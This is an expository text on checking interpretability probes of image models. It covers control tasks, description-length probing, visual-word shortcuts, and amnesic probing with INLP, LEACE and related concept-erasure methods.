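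That study also addresses one of the difficulties above by including only models with similar training setups, all with public weights and trained on the standard ImageNet set. Its 2025 supplement lists 22 models, which the researchers chose to cover the main approaches while keeping architectures comparable. DINO appears as both a ResNet-50 and a transformer, so the effect of the architecture can be separated from that of the training method. With 22 models instead of four, a correlation of about 0.42 would be significant at the 5% level, so a visual-word study on the same set could test the claim that probing scores and ImageNet accuracy are unrelated.

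## Checking that a probe's score means something

SimCLR v2's Word Content score of 0.80 depends on the representation, the probe and the labels. The representation may contain information about visual words. But the probe may also have found a shortcut, or the labels may follow so closely from a photograph's class that any good classifier could predict them. To separate these explanations, researchers change the representation, the probe or the labels, keep the other two fixed, and retrain the probe.

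### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known check changes the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang started from the observation that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves everything about its input.

To measure how much a probe learns by itself, they use a control task, which has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task but assigns the answers at random. The real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help here. The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag, which it can do only for words that it met in training.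 The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word in its context.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
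| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task, but it also lets the probe memorise most of a meaningless task. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably help. With two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4. Much smaller hidden layers worked better.

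Selectivity can also change which representation looks better. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's input vectors. The second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, even though its accuracy alone would suggest it had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer and the untrained network make it easier to tell which word a vector stands for, and a probe can often guess the part of speech from the word alone. The second layer makes the word harder to identify, so the probe has to use something the network learned.

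A probe with low selectivity can still be useful. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the most accurate probes had hidden layers even after tuning for selectivity. The simpler probes apparently couldn't extract some of the grammatical information.

### Objections to control tasks

A probe's accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's results, subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer, 65.2% with the second and 75.7% with the untrained network. They had reasoned that, because the answers are random, only the probe itself can learn a control task, and these scores don't quite fit that.

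*Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probes a language model through prompts, ran into the same problem. Its method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This gap would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper therefore rejects the assumption that a representation can't encode the answers when the labels are random. If the control score came from the probe alone, the probe should do equally well on any representation. A vector that identifies the word supplies most of what the control task requires, and the probe only has to learn which arbitrary tag goes with each word.

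Another objection is that selectivity may differ little from other criteria. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compares it with information gain, which measures how much more a probe can learn from a representation than from a degraded version of it. The two criteria have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy, the loss that probes minimise in training. In English, French and Spanish, selectivity measured by accuracy correlated only weakly with information gain measured by cross-entropy (0.09 to 0.16), but the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlated just as weakly (0.06 to 0.18). The choice between accuracy and cross-entropy may therefore matter as much as the choice of control.

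### Measuring a probe in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that also reflects the effort a probe needs to achieve it. Suppose Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 and 3.3 bits for 0.1.

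Bob needs the probe too, so the bits needed to describe it count towards the total. The online code is one way to include them. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any model, and both of them train the same probe on those labels. She uses this probe to send the next 0.1%, they retrain on everything sent so far, and the blocks roughly double in size until Bob has all the labels. The total is small if the probe becomes good after few examples, which happens when the property follows a simple rule, whereas memorising an arbitrary list takes many more examples.

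With a large two-layer probe on ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control. Sending the labels took 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control under a code that directly counts the bits for the probe's weights, and 96 and 515 under the online code. For the input vectors below that layer, accuracy was higher on the control than on the real task, 96.3% against 93.7%, so selectivity was negative. The real labels still took fewer bits to send, 163 kilobits against 267. Codelength also stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy varied.

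Anyone who measures codelength for visual words should turn off oversampling, because it inflates the predicted probabilities, which hardly affects the AUC but adds heavily to the codelength. The probe's codelength should then be compared with that of a model that uses only the word's frequency. For a word that occurs in 5% of photographs, that model needs 0.29 bits per photograph, or about 370 kilobits for ImageNet's training set. A probe has found information about the word only if it needs fewer bits than that.

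### Controls for visual words

The main text of the 2021 paper by Basaj and colleagues has no control task. The controls suggested here are proposals, not published experiments.

The probe is the least likely source of a misleading score because it is linear. A yes/no probe has 2,049 values to fit, far too few to memorise hundreds of thousands of photographs. The representation and the labels need more attention.

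An untrained network is a useful control because a ResNet-50 with random weights can still preserve some colour and coarse texture. A probe may therefore detect grass from its green colour. If such a network scored 0.72 on Word Content, training would account for only 0.08 of SimCLR v2's 0.80, even though that score is 0.30 above chance. The control matters most for Character Bin, since the amount of grey around a patch probably survives random weights. Averaging over several random networks would be safer than using one.

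A control that takes less work is to replace the representations with random vectors. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, did this for the ten sentence tasks of Conneau and colleagues and got AUCs within about 0.001 of 0.5, the chance level. They also replaced each vector with a random one of the same norm, or geometric length. For sentence vectors built from GloVe, an older set of word vectors, this lowered the AUC on the Sentence Length task from 0.948 to 0.548, so the norms alone held a little information. Similarly, the representation of a crowded photograph might have a larger norm than that of a plain one.

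Klubička and Kelleher trained each probe 50 times and computed 99% confidence intervals. On the language version of Odd Man Out, GloVe scored 0.529 ± 0.002 and random vectors scored 0.499 ± 0.002, so the signal was tiny but real. SwAV scored 0.530 on the image version, but without a confidence interval it's unclear whether that differs from chance.

In the extended version, a visual word is a group of about 120 similar concepts. The closest equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would group the concepts at random instead. Each concept would keep its group in every photograph, so a probe could learn the task, but only by recognising concepts separately.

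Shuffling the 6,000 concepts into 50 new groups would change how often each word occurs. For example, a lawn may produce 30 patches that match several grass concepts. These all count as one word in the real dictionary, but shuffling would scatter them over many groups, so each group would occur in more photographs. To keep the frequencies equal, a researcher could build a random group for each real word, adding one concept at a time until the group occurs in the same share of photographs as the word.

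If the real words averaged 0.80 and the random groups 0.60, the probe would benefit from the resemblance between a word's members. If the random groups instead reached 0.78, the real words' score would mostly reflect how well the representation identifies individual concepts or classes. As with the language controls, the random-group score would depend on both the representation and the probe.

ACE finds concepts class by class, and the TCAV filter keeps those that matter to a class. A photograph's class alone may therefore predict which words the photograph contains. A control for this gives each photograph a score equal to the share of training photographs in its class that contain the word.

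Suppose grass occurs in 90% of the photographs in 100 classes and in 10% of the photographs in the other 900. Half of the photographs with grass then belong to those 100 classes, compared with 1.2% of the photographs without grass. Predicting grass from the class alone gives an AUC of 0.74, so a probe with an AUC of 0.80 would capture little about grass beyond which classes it usually appears in.

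A stricter version computes the AUC separately within each class and averages the results. A representation that encodes only the class would score 0.5. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so the standard error would be at least 0.08 for a single class but roughly 0.003 for the average over 1,000 classes. Class doesn't seem to be the whole explanation for the published scores, since SwAV is the best of the four models on ImageNet and the worst on Word Content.

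### The labelling network's point of view

Even a probe that passes all these controls predicts labels that GoogLeNet produced. GoogLeNet is neutral among the four models, but it has its own biases. It was trained on ImageNet's labels, so it separates patches whose differences help distinguish the 1,000 classes and may merge patches whose differences don't.

Suppose GoogLeNet gives wet and dry asphalt nearly the same vector. Both then belong to the same visual word, and telling them apart doesn't raise a self-supervised model's score. Another model may group patches sensibly by a feature that GoogLeNet ignores and score poorly as a result. Word Content therefore partly measures agreement with a supervised network, and it favors self-supervised methods whose features resemble GoogLeNet's.

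The most direct test is to keep the superpixels and settings the same and rebuild the dictionary with other labelling networks, such as a self-supervised network from outside the study and one trained on image-caption pairs. If the four models keep their ranking, the labelling network matters little. The ranking may well change, since SwAV's deficit on Word Content shrank with the second dictionary even though GoogLeNet labelled the superpixels for both.

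It would also help to probe GoogLeNet's own representation of whole photographs. If that probe reached only 0.85, SimCLR v2's 0.80 would be close to the best we could expect from these labels. The 0.85 would not be a strict limit, because GoogLeNet assigned the words from stretched patches on grey rather than whole photographs.

### Explanations that change with the photographs

Labels drawn by people would avoid the dependence on GoogLeNet, but the choice of photographs would still matter. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with two data sets in which people had labelled objects and parts. The data sets were ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

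For 32 concepts that were common enough in the combined data, they learned a concept activation vector from each data set. TCAV uses the same kind of vector to score ACE's concepts. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Of the five concepts they listed, "ceiling" had the most similar vectors, at 0.27, while "rock" had a similarity of −0.02.

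Two nearly perpendicular directions can both detect a concept because a network also represents many things that appear alongside it. If the dogs in one data set lie on sofas and those in the other run on grass, each classifier can rely partly on the surroundings. Dogs also appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

The explanations changed with the data as well. With ADE20k, the concepts that best explained the prediction "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". Another method labels single neurons by the concept that activates them most. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels with the two datasets. For example, it labeled one neuron a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

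Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with photographs similar to those it was trained on. The visual-word studies do this, since the four models, GoogLeNet, the dictionary and the probes all use ImageNet. The results may not hold for other kinds of photographs. They may also depend on which ImageNet photographs were sampled, because ACE takes only a few dozen from each class. Rebuilding the dictionary with a different sample from each class would show how many of the visual words reappear.

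The same study tested whether concepts are easier to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. An explanation such as "the network recognises a bathroom by the toilet" suggests that the network can detect toilets at least as well as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the features of a ResNet-18 and scored them by normalised average precision, which measures how many of a classifier's top-ranked images are correct, adjusted for how common each concept is.

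The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. In a second comparison, on bird species, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five concepts that best explained it, which ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". There were exceptions, such as "pasture" at 19.2% and "cow" at 63.7%.

A visual word that is harder to read from the representation than the class is unlikely to be a step towards recognising that class. Even a word that is easy to read may play no part in the classification, and researchers can test this only by removing it from the representation. In the amnesic probing paper, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how easily a property can be read and how much removing it affects the model's predictions.

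The experiment also shows why AUC alone can make a probe for a rare word look better than it is. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of photographs, and a probe flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Its AUC is 0.85 if it gives only yes/no answers, but just 7.5% of the photographs it flags contain the word. Visual-word studies could report normalised average precision alongside AUC.

### Shortcuts in the pictures

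Some properties leave visible traces unrelated to what the probe is supposed to measure, such as the width of a printed word. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) controls for width by replacing each word with a blank rectangle in the same style and position, with a width proportional to the number of letters. A probe trained on the rectangles can use the width but not the letters.

They first rescale accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1:

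gain = (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

They then subtract the gain for rectangles from the gain for words. With four length bins, chance accuracy is 25%, so a probe with 85% accuracy on words and 70% on rectangles would have gains of 0.8 and 0.6, and an adjusted score of 0.2.

The subtraction is a cautious correction, because if probes on both words and rectangles were perfect, the adjusted score would be 0 even if the network did count letters. Matching the examples in advance avoids this problem. For a task that separates abstract from concrete words, the same researchers chose words so that both groups had the same distribution of word lengths.

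They also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and accuracy stayed near chance. This is a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's control, because no probe can predict labels assigned at random to each test example. It mainly catches errors such as copies of a test image in the training data.

Character Bin could use its own version of the rectangles, replacing each superpixel with a silhouette that has the same outline and grey background but is filled with the superpixel's average colour. If a probe on silhouettes scored close to the published 0.94 to 0.96, the published scores would be weak evidence that the networks represent the contents of a patch.

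In Semantic Odd Man Out, pasting in a replacement patch leaves a seam that a probe could detect as a shortcut. The 2021 results suggest that probes may be doing this, because the choice of replacement word made no clear difference. If a probe relied on which things belong together, some replacements should be easier to detect than others.

The natural control is to replace a patch with one from another photograph that has the same visual word. Same-word and different-word replacements both leave a seam, but only the latter introduce a word that may not belong. If a probe trained to tell the two apart has an AUC above 0.5, it must be using something other than the mere presence of a seam. A probe trained to separate intact photographs from those with same-word replacements is also useful. If that probe scored 0.80 and the original task 0.85, most of the original score would be achievable without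 any change of word.

A visual word can be broad, so a same-word replacement can still look wrong, such as a patch of dry yellow grass placed on a green lawn. Taking the new patch from the same concept, instead of only the same word, would reduce this problem. A patch with a different word also tends to differ more in colour from its surroundings, which makes its seam sharper. Comparing same-word and different-word replacements is therefore fair only if the researcher matches the two sets of photographs on the size of the colour change along the border.

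### Testing the test

A control can fail too, so it helps to test it on cases with a known answer. Kumar and Ahuja did this in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) for measures of faithfulness, which estimate how well a set of concepts accounts for a network's output. They built three explanations of a ResNet-50. The first was perfect because it was the network's own final layer, with each class's weights as a concept. The second kept these concepts but gave them random importance, and the third randomised the concepts as well. A sound measure should give the first a perfect score and the others progressively worse ones.

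Two earlier measures failed. One ignored importance, so it gave the second explanation a perfect score. The other trains a small network to connect the concepts to the output. That network reproduced the ResNet's top choice for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and 97.6% with the fully random one.

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), predicts each of the network's outputs as a weighted sum of concept scores and compares all the predictions with the actual outputs. The error in the predicted probabilities was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importance and 0.883 with everything random. With random importance, the weighted sum still picked the network's top class for 97.5% of images, so checking only the top class would have missed the failure.

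SURF works only on a network's final layer, so it can't assess concepts from the middle of GoogLeNet. Its idea of a test with a known answer is easier to reuse. For Word Content, a researcher could take random vectors of 2,048 numbers and overwrite 50 of the numbers in each with a photograph's 50 word labels. The probes should then reach an AUC of 1. The AUC should be about 0.80 if the researcher flips a random fifth of the inserted labels, and 0.5 if they insert none. Any other result would point to an error in the code or training.

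Kumar and Ahuja also found that several concept methods that looked faithful by earlier measures were not. One reason they give is that most methods find concepts in images of a single class, and these concepts describe other classes poorly. The visual vocabulary also takes concepts from one class and uses them to label photographs of all the others. Comparing a word's score on the classes that supplied its concepts with its score on the remaining classes would show how much this matters.

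### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A probe with a hidden layer clearly beats a linear one | The probe memorises, or the network stores the property in a non-linear form | Control task; description length |
| All models score high on Character Bin | The grey background reveals the patch's size | Blank silhouettes; untrained network |
| All models have similar Word Content scores | The class predicts the words, or wrong labels limit the score | Class-only predictor; probe on GoogLeNet's own vector |
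| The order of the models changes with the dictionary | Choice of labelling network, sample or clustering | New dictionaries from other networks and photographs |
| Odd Man Out scores are high for any replacement word | The probe detects the seam | Same-word replacements |
| The AUC is high, but most flagged photographs lack the word | The word is rare | Normalised average precision |
| The score is barely above 0.5 | Chance, or a very weak signal | Random vectors; confidence intervals |

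## Testing whether the model uses what it encodes

A representation can encode information that a task doesn't need, such as whether the sky is blue. A probe for blue sky can score well even if the linear layer that classifies ImageNet photographs gives no weight to the direction the probe found. The probe and the layer are separate classifiers trained on the same vector, so a good probe score doesn't show that the layer uses the information.

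In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a property by deleting it from the representation and measuring how much worse the model does on its task. They tried this on BERT, a language model that predicts words, by deleting grammatical properties from its final vectors. Before any deletion, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time, because the word was visible in the input in this version of the test.

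| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Always guessing the commonest label | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | Word prediction after deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
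| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could tell where phrases start far better than guessing, yet deleting that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Deleting part of speech harmed them a lot, and BERT often put a content word where a function word belonged, such as "rotate" for "and". Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the harm from deletion, though six is a small sample.

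The last column is a control, because any large deletion does harm. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, and deleting 738 random directions almost destroys the model's performance, so only about five points of the damage from deleting grammatical roles can be due to the roles themselves.

As a second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the deleted property by attaching the correct label to each stripped vector and retraining the output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for part of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical role, which suggests that the deletion had removed other useful information. They call this control selectivity, but it isn't Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.

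### Deleting a property by projection

Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to delete a property. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had developed INLP in *Null It Out* (2020) to keep classifiers from using attributes such as gender.

A yes/no probe computes w·x + b, so only the part of x that lies along w affects its answer. If w has length 1, that part is (w·x)w, and INLP subtracts it:

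Px = x − (w·x)w = (I − ww^T)x

Here I is the identity matrix and ww^T is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is w_i × w_j. Because w·w = 1, the probe's sum for the new vector is w·Px = w·x − w·x = 0. Only the constant b is left, so the probe gives every photograph the same answer.

For example, suppose a representation has only two numbers, a probe has w = (0.6, 0.8) and a photograph has x = (3, 1). Then w·x = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6w, or (1.56, 2.08), from x gives Px = (1.44, −1.08). The probe's score for this vector is 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0.

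Projecting out a probe's direction blocks that probe, but a new probe may find the property in what remains. Suppose the model represents each photograph with two numbers, and the average for photographs with grass minus the average for those without is (3, 1). The two groups are the same size, and within each group the numbers are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1. The best linear probe has direction (0.6, 0.8), because it gives more weight to the number that varies less, and it is right 82% of the time. After the projection, the averages still differ by (1.44, −1.08), and a new probe is right 70% of the time.

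INLP therefore trains a second probe on the projected vectors, deletes its direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing. Multiplying all the projections together gives a single matrix that deletes the property from any vector. Each round with a yes/no probe removes one dimension. In the two-number example, the second round removes the last dimension, so every photograph ends up with the same vector.

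### The image version

Oleszkiewicz and colleagues applied this test to the 50 visual words and the same four self-supervised models. For each word, they trained probes on the Word Content labels and used INLP to remove the word from the 2,048-number vectors. They then trained the ImageNet layer for 100 epochs on the original vectors and again on the stripped ones. They measured a word's influence by the change in top-5 accuracy, the share of validation photographs whose correct class gets one of the layer's five highest scores.

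In the paper's text, the procedure repeats until the probe's accuracy is random, but in Algorithm 1 it repeats until the accuracy is at least 1/2, which any working probe satisfies. As printed, the algorithm would usually stop after one round and leave most of the information about the word in place. The inequality is almost certainly reversed, since the text describes a product of several projections.

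Even with the sign corrected, 1/2 is the guessing rate only if half the photographs contain the word. For a rare word, always answering "no" is far more accurate. Elazar and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping when accuracy came within one point of the frequency of the most common label. Such a tolerance also prevents extra rounds that only fit noise.

To find out which kinds of word matter, the group surveyed 97 volunteers. Their average age was 25, and about 71% were students or graduates of computer science and related fields. The volunteers studied examples chosen by a trained cognitive scientist, completed two practice trials, and then rated words on Marr's six features, as in the extended version's survey. The group split the 50 words across four versions of the questionnaire, one with 20 words and three with 10, so roughly a quarter of the volunteers rated each word.

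The group used these ratings to rank the words for each feature, then deleted the top five and recorded the drop in accuracy. The table shows the percentage points lost, with averages calculated from the published figures.

| | Top-5 accuracy before | Brightness | Colour | Texture | Lines | Shape | Form | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 82.5% | 3.09 | 4.27 | 3.84 | 4.04 | 2.98 | 4.73 | 3.83 |
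| SimCLR v2 | 86.0% | 2.00 | 2.44 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.12 |
| BYOL | 86.5% | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.35 | 2.75 | 2.36 | 3.49 | 3.05 |
| SwAV | 92.4% | 2.20 | 2.94 | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.00 | 2.09 | 1.94 |
| Average | | 2.82 | 3.26 | 2.34 | 2.58 | 2.21 | 3.21 | |

Colour and form produce the largest losses, at about 3.2 points each, followed by texture at 2.3 and shape at 2.2. The losses vary more between models than between features, and MoCo v1 loses about twice as much as SwAV.

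Oleszkiewicz and colleagues state that, except for MoCo v1, the representations are least sensitive to the removal of texture, but their table doesn't clearly support this for any of the other three models. SwAV loses 1.56 points when texture is removed and only 1.00 when shape is removed, and they also say that SwAV is least sensitive to shape. For BYOL, texture causes the smallest loss by only 0.01 points, or about five of the 50,000 validation photographs. For SimCLR v2, the loss from texture is smaller than the loss from lines by 0.08 points, or about 40 photographs. If two versions of a classifier disagree on 1,000 photographs, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 32 between them.

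The abstract's claim that removing form hurts much more than removing texture is better supported. Removing form hurts more in all four models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

The ranking also depends on how many words are deleted. When the group deleted only a few, deleting words for brightness and colour did the most damage in several models, but words for form caught up as the group deleted more. The group suggests that words for three-dimensional forms are more varied than words for a colour, so deleting one removes less of what they have in common.

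The correlation between these losses and the Word Content scores ranges from 0.14 for SimCLR v2 to 0.52 for MoCo v1. Squaring these correlations shows that a word's readability explains between 2% and 27% of the variation in the loss from deleting it. In SimCLR v2, words for lines and words for forms are about equally readable, but the loss from deleting forms is 0.8 points larger. This agrees with what Elazar and colleagues found in language.

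### How much of the damage is due to the word

The image study doesn't report either of Elazar and colleagues' controls, which are deleting random directions and adding the correct word labels back to the stripped vectors. It also doesn't report how many directions were deleted for each word, which matters because larger deletions do more harm whatever they contain. If words for form need 20 rounds each and words for shape need 10, deleting five of each removes 100 directions in one case and 50 in the other. A difference in the number of directions deleted could explain some or all of the difference between 3.2 and 2.2 points.

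Elazar and colleagues declined to rank their properties by importance because they had deleted 738 directions for one property and 36 for another. They described relative importance as an unanswered question. The image study's main results are rankings of this kind.

The random control can overturn a result. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with INLP and two newer methods. Each cell in this table gives BERT's word prediction accuracy after deleting the property, then its accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any deletion was 94.1%.

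| Deletion method | Grammatical role | Part of speech (45 classes) | Part of speech (12 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those two results are no evidence that BERT uses the property. The newer methods passed this control every time, and their effects were much smaller. The damage from removing grammatical role fell from 85 points with INLP to 7 with LEACE, because INLP deleted 779 directions and LEACE only 41. An INLP result can therefore greatly overstate how much a model depends on a property.

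### One direction for each word

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear probes can't beat a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average vector. Mean projection and LEACE both rely on this result. Equal averages are enough because a linear probe's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector. If photographs with and without grass have the same average vector, the probe's average output is the same for both. With the usual convex losses, the probe then can't do better than ignoring its input.

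Deleting a yes/no property therefore only requires making two averages equal, and mean projection does this by removing the one direction that joins them. In the example, that is the direction of (3, 1), and removing it leaves nothing for a second probe to detect. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared one such projection with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

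LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the averages equal, and it changes the vectors as little as possible while doing so. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

where μ is the average of all the vectors, W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Q is the projection onto the direction that separates the groups after rescaling. For the grass example, this simplifies to

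r(x) = x − (w·(x − μ) / 2.6) × (3, 1)

with w = (0.6, 0.8) as before. LEACE measures how far a vector lies along the direction that the best probe reads, then moves it back along the line between the two averages. In this example, LEACE changes the vectors by an average squared distance of 5.6. Mean projection changes them by 6.2 and two rounds of INLP by 7.5, which is all the variation there was.

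Belrose and colleagues also repeated an amnesic probing experiment on BERT. LEACE deleted part of speech by removing 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and still hadn't deleted the property completely. The layer where part of speech appeared to matter most also depended on the method. Deleting it did the most damage at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP.

LEACE would delete one direction per visual word, or at most five of the 2,048 dimensions for a feature. Every feature would lose the same number of dimensions, which would remove the main obstacle to ranking features. The guarantee is exact only for the photographs used to compute the averages, but with a training set as large as ImageNet's, the error on new photographs should be small.

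### When the word and the class go together

Even if we delete fewer directions, a probe for a word may still depend on other things that accompany the word. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the features caused by the concept can predict it perfectly on their own. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the gap between examples with and without the concept. If a feature that matters for the main task also separates the hardest examples, giving it a little weight widens the gap. The probe's direction then tilts towards the task feature, so deleting that direction damages the feature.

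They tested the consequence with classifiers that could not have learned to use a concept. For example, they trained a language model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using training examples that either all contained negation words or all lacked them, so that negation couldn't help. Removing negation from the model's representations should not have affected its accuracy. But INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

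Kumar and colleagues recommend this as a check on any removal method. For visual words, one could take classes whose photographs sometimes contain grass, train a classifier on only the photographs without grass, and then delete grass. Any loss of accuracy would be a false alarm, and its size would show how far to trust the published losses.

LEACE doesn't train a probe, but it has a related problem. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a property and a task label are associated, no method can hide the property from linear probes both over the whole data set and within each task class without destroying the linear signal for the task. A classifier's average task scores normally differ between photographs with and without the property, because the two groups contain different mixes of classes. Hiding the property over the whole data set forces that difference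 to zero.

Suppose a classifier separates animals from objects with an AUC of 0.90, and its score carries no information about grass beyond the class. Half the photographs show animals, which appear in 75% of the photographs with grass and 25% of those without. If erasing grass only shifts the scores so that photographs with and without grass have the same average, the formula in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* predicts that the AUC for comparing animals on grass with objects off grass falls to 0.74, while the AUC for comparing animals off grass with objects on grass rises to 0.97. The first kind of pair is far more common, so the overall AUC drops to 0.81, even though the classifier never used grass as such.

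The same formula predicts almost no loss for distinguishing a single ImageNet class from the other 999, because one class makes up only 0.1% of the photographs. The loss occurs mainly in broad distinctions that correlate with the surroundings, such as animals versus objects.

He, Li and colleagues tested their prediction on four vision models and 85 pairs of facial attributes (a pair might be a hairstyle and a gender). The predicted losses tracked the measured ones. LEACE left the erased attribute detectable within the task classes in all four models. They propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that makes the averages equal within each task class but keeps the difference due to the classes themselves. On chest X-rays where a chest tube often accompanies a collapsed lung, ordinary LEACE reduced accuracy for the lung condition, and TC-LEACE recovered most of that loss.

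Their task had two classes, so TC-LEACE deleted at most two directions. Applied directly to ImageNet, it could delete up to one direction per class for a single visual word, or nearly half of the 2,048 dimensions. A practical version could take the difference between photographs with and without the word in each class, average it over all the classes, and delete that one direction. This would hide the word only on average across classes, but it would delete far less.

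### Retraining the last layer

Elazar and colleagues kept BERT's output layer fixed when they deleted a property, except in the control that added the labels back. The image study instead trains a new ImageNet layer on the vectors after deletion. With a fixed layer, the drop in performance shows how much the existing classifier depends on the deleted directions. With a new layer, it shows how much of the information needed for ImageNet can't be replaced from the remaining directions. For example, if someone deletes the visual word for wheels, a new layer can learn to recognise cars by their windows, and the drop will be small even if the old layer relied heavily on wheels.

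The losses in the table therefore show what ImageNet classification requires, which doesn't quite answer the question in the paper's title. Training one layer on the original vectors and then testing it on both versions would measure reliance more directly. It would also take less computation than training a layer for every deletion.

Retraining can also undo part of what a deletion achieved. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of the gap in hit rate between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158. Although gender was no longer linearly readable over the whole data set, the new classifier still treated men and women in the same profession differently.

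*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which deletes a concept while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task label. It also proves that if a layer is retrained to its unique best fit without regularisation, any two projections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions. SPLICE, LEACE and mean projection would then all give the same ImageNet accuracy for a yes/no visual word. Intuitively, an invertible linear map connects the differently projected vectors, and the new layer can absorb it into its weights.

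In the image study's design, the result depends mainly on which directions are deleted. LEACE's advantage over INLP would come from deleting fewer of them, and its choice of where to move the vectors would make little difference. That choice matters more if the layer stays fixed or training uses regularisation. It may also matter here, because 100 epochs may be too few to reach the best fit.

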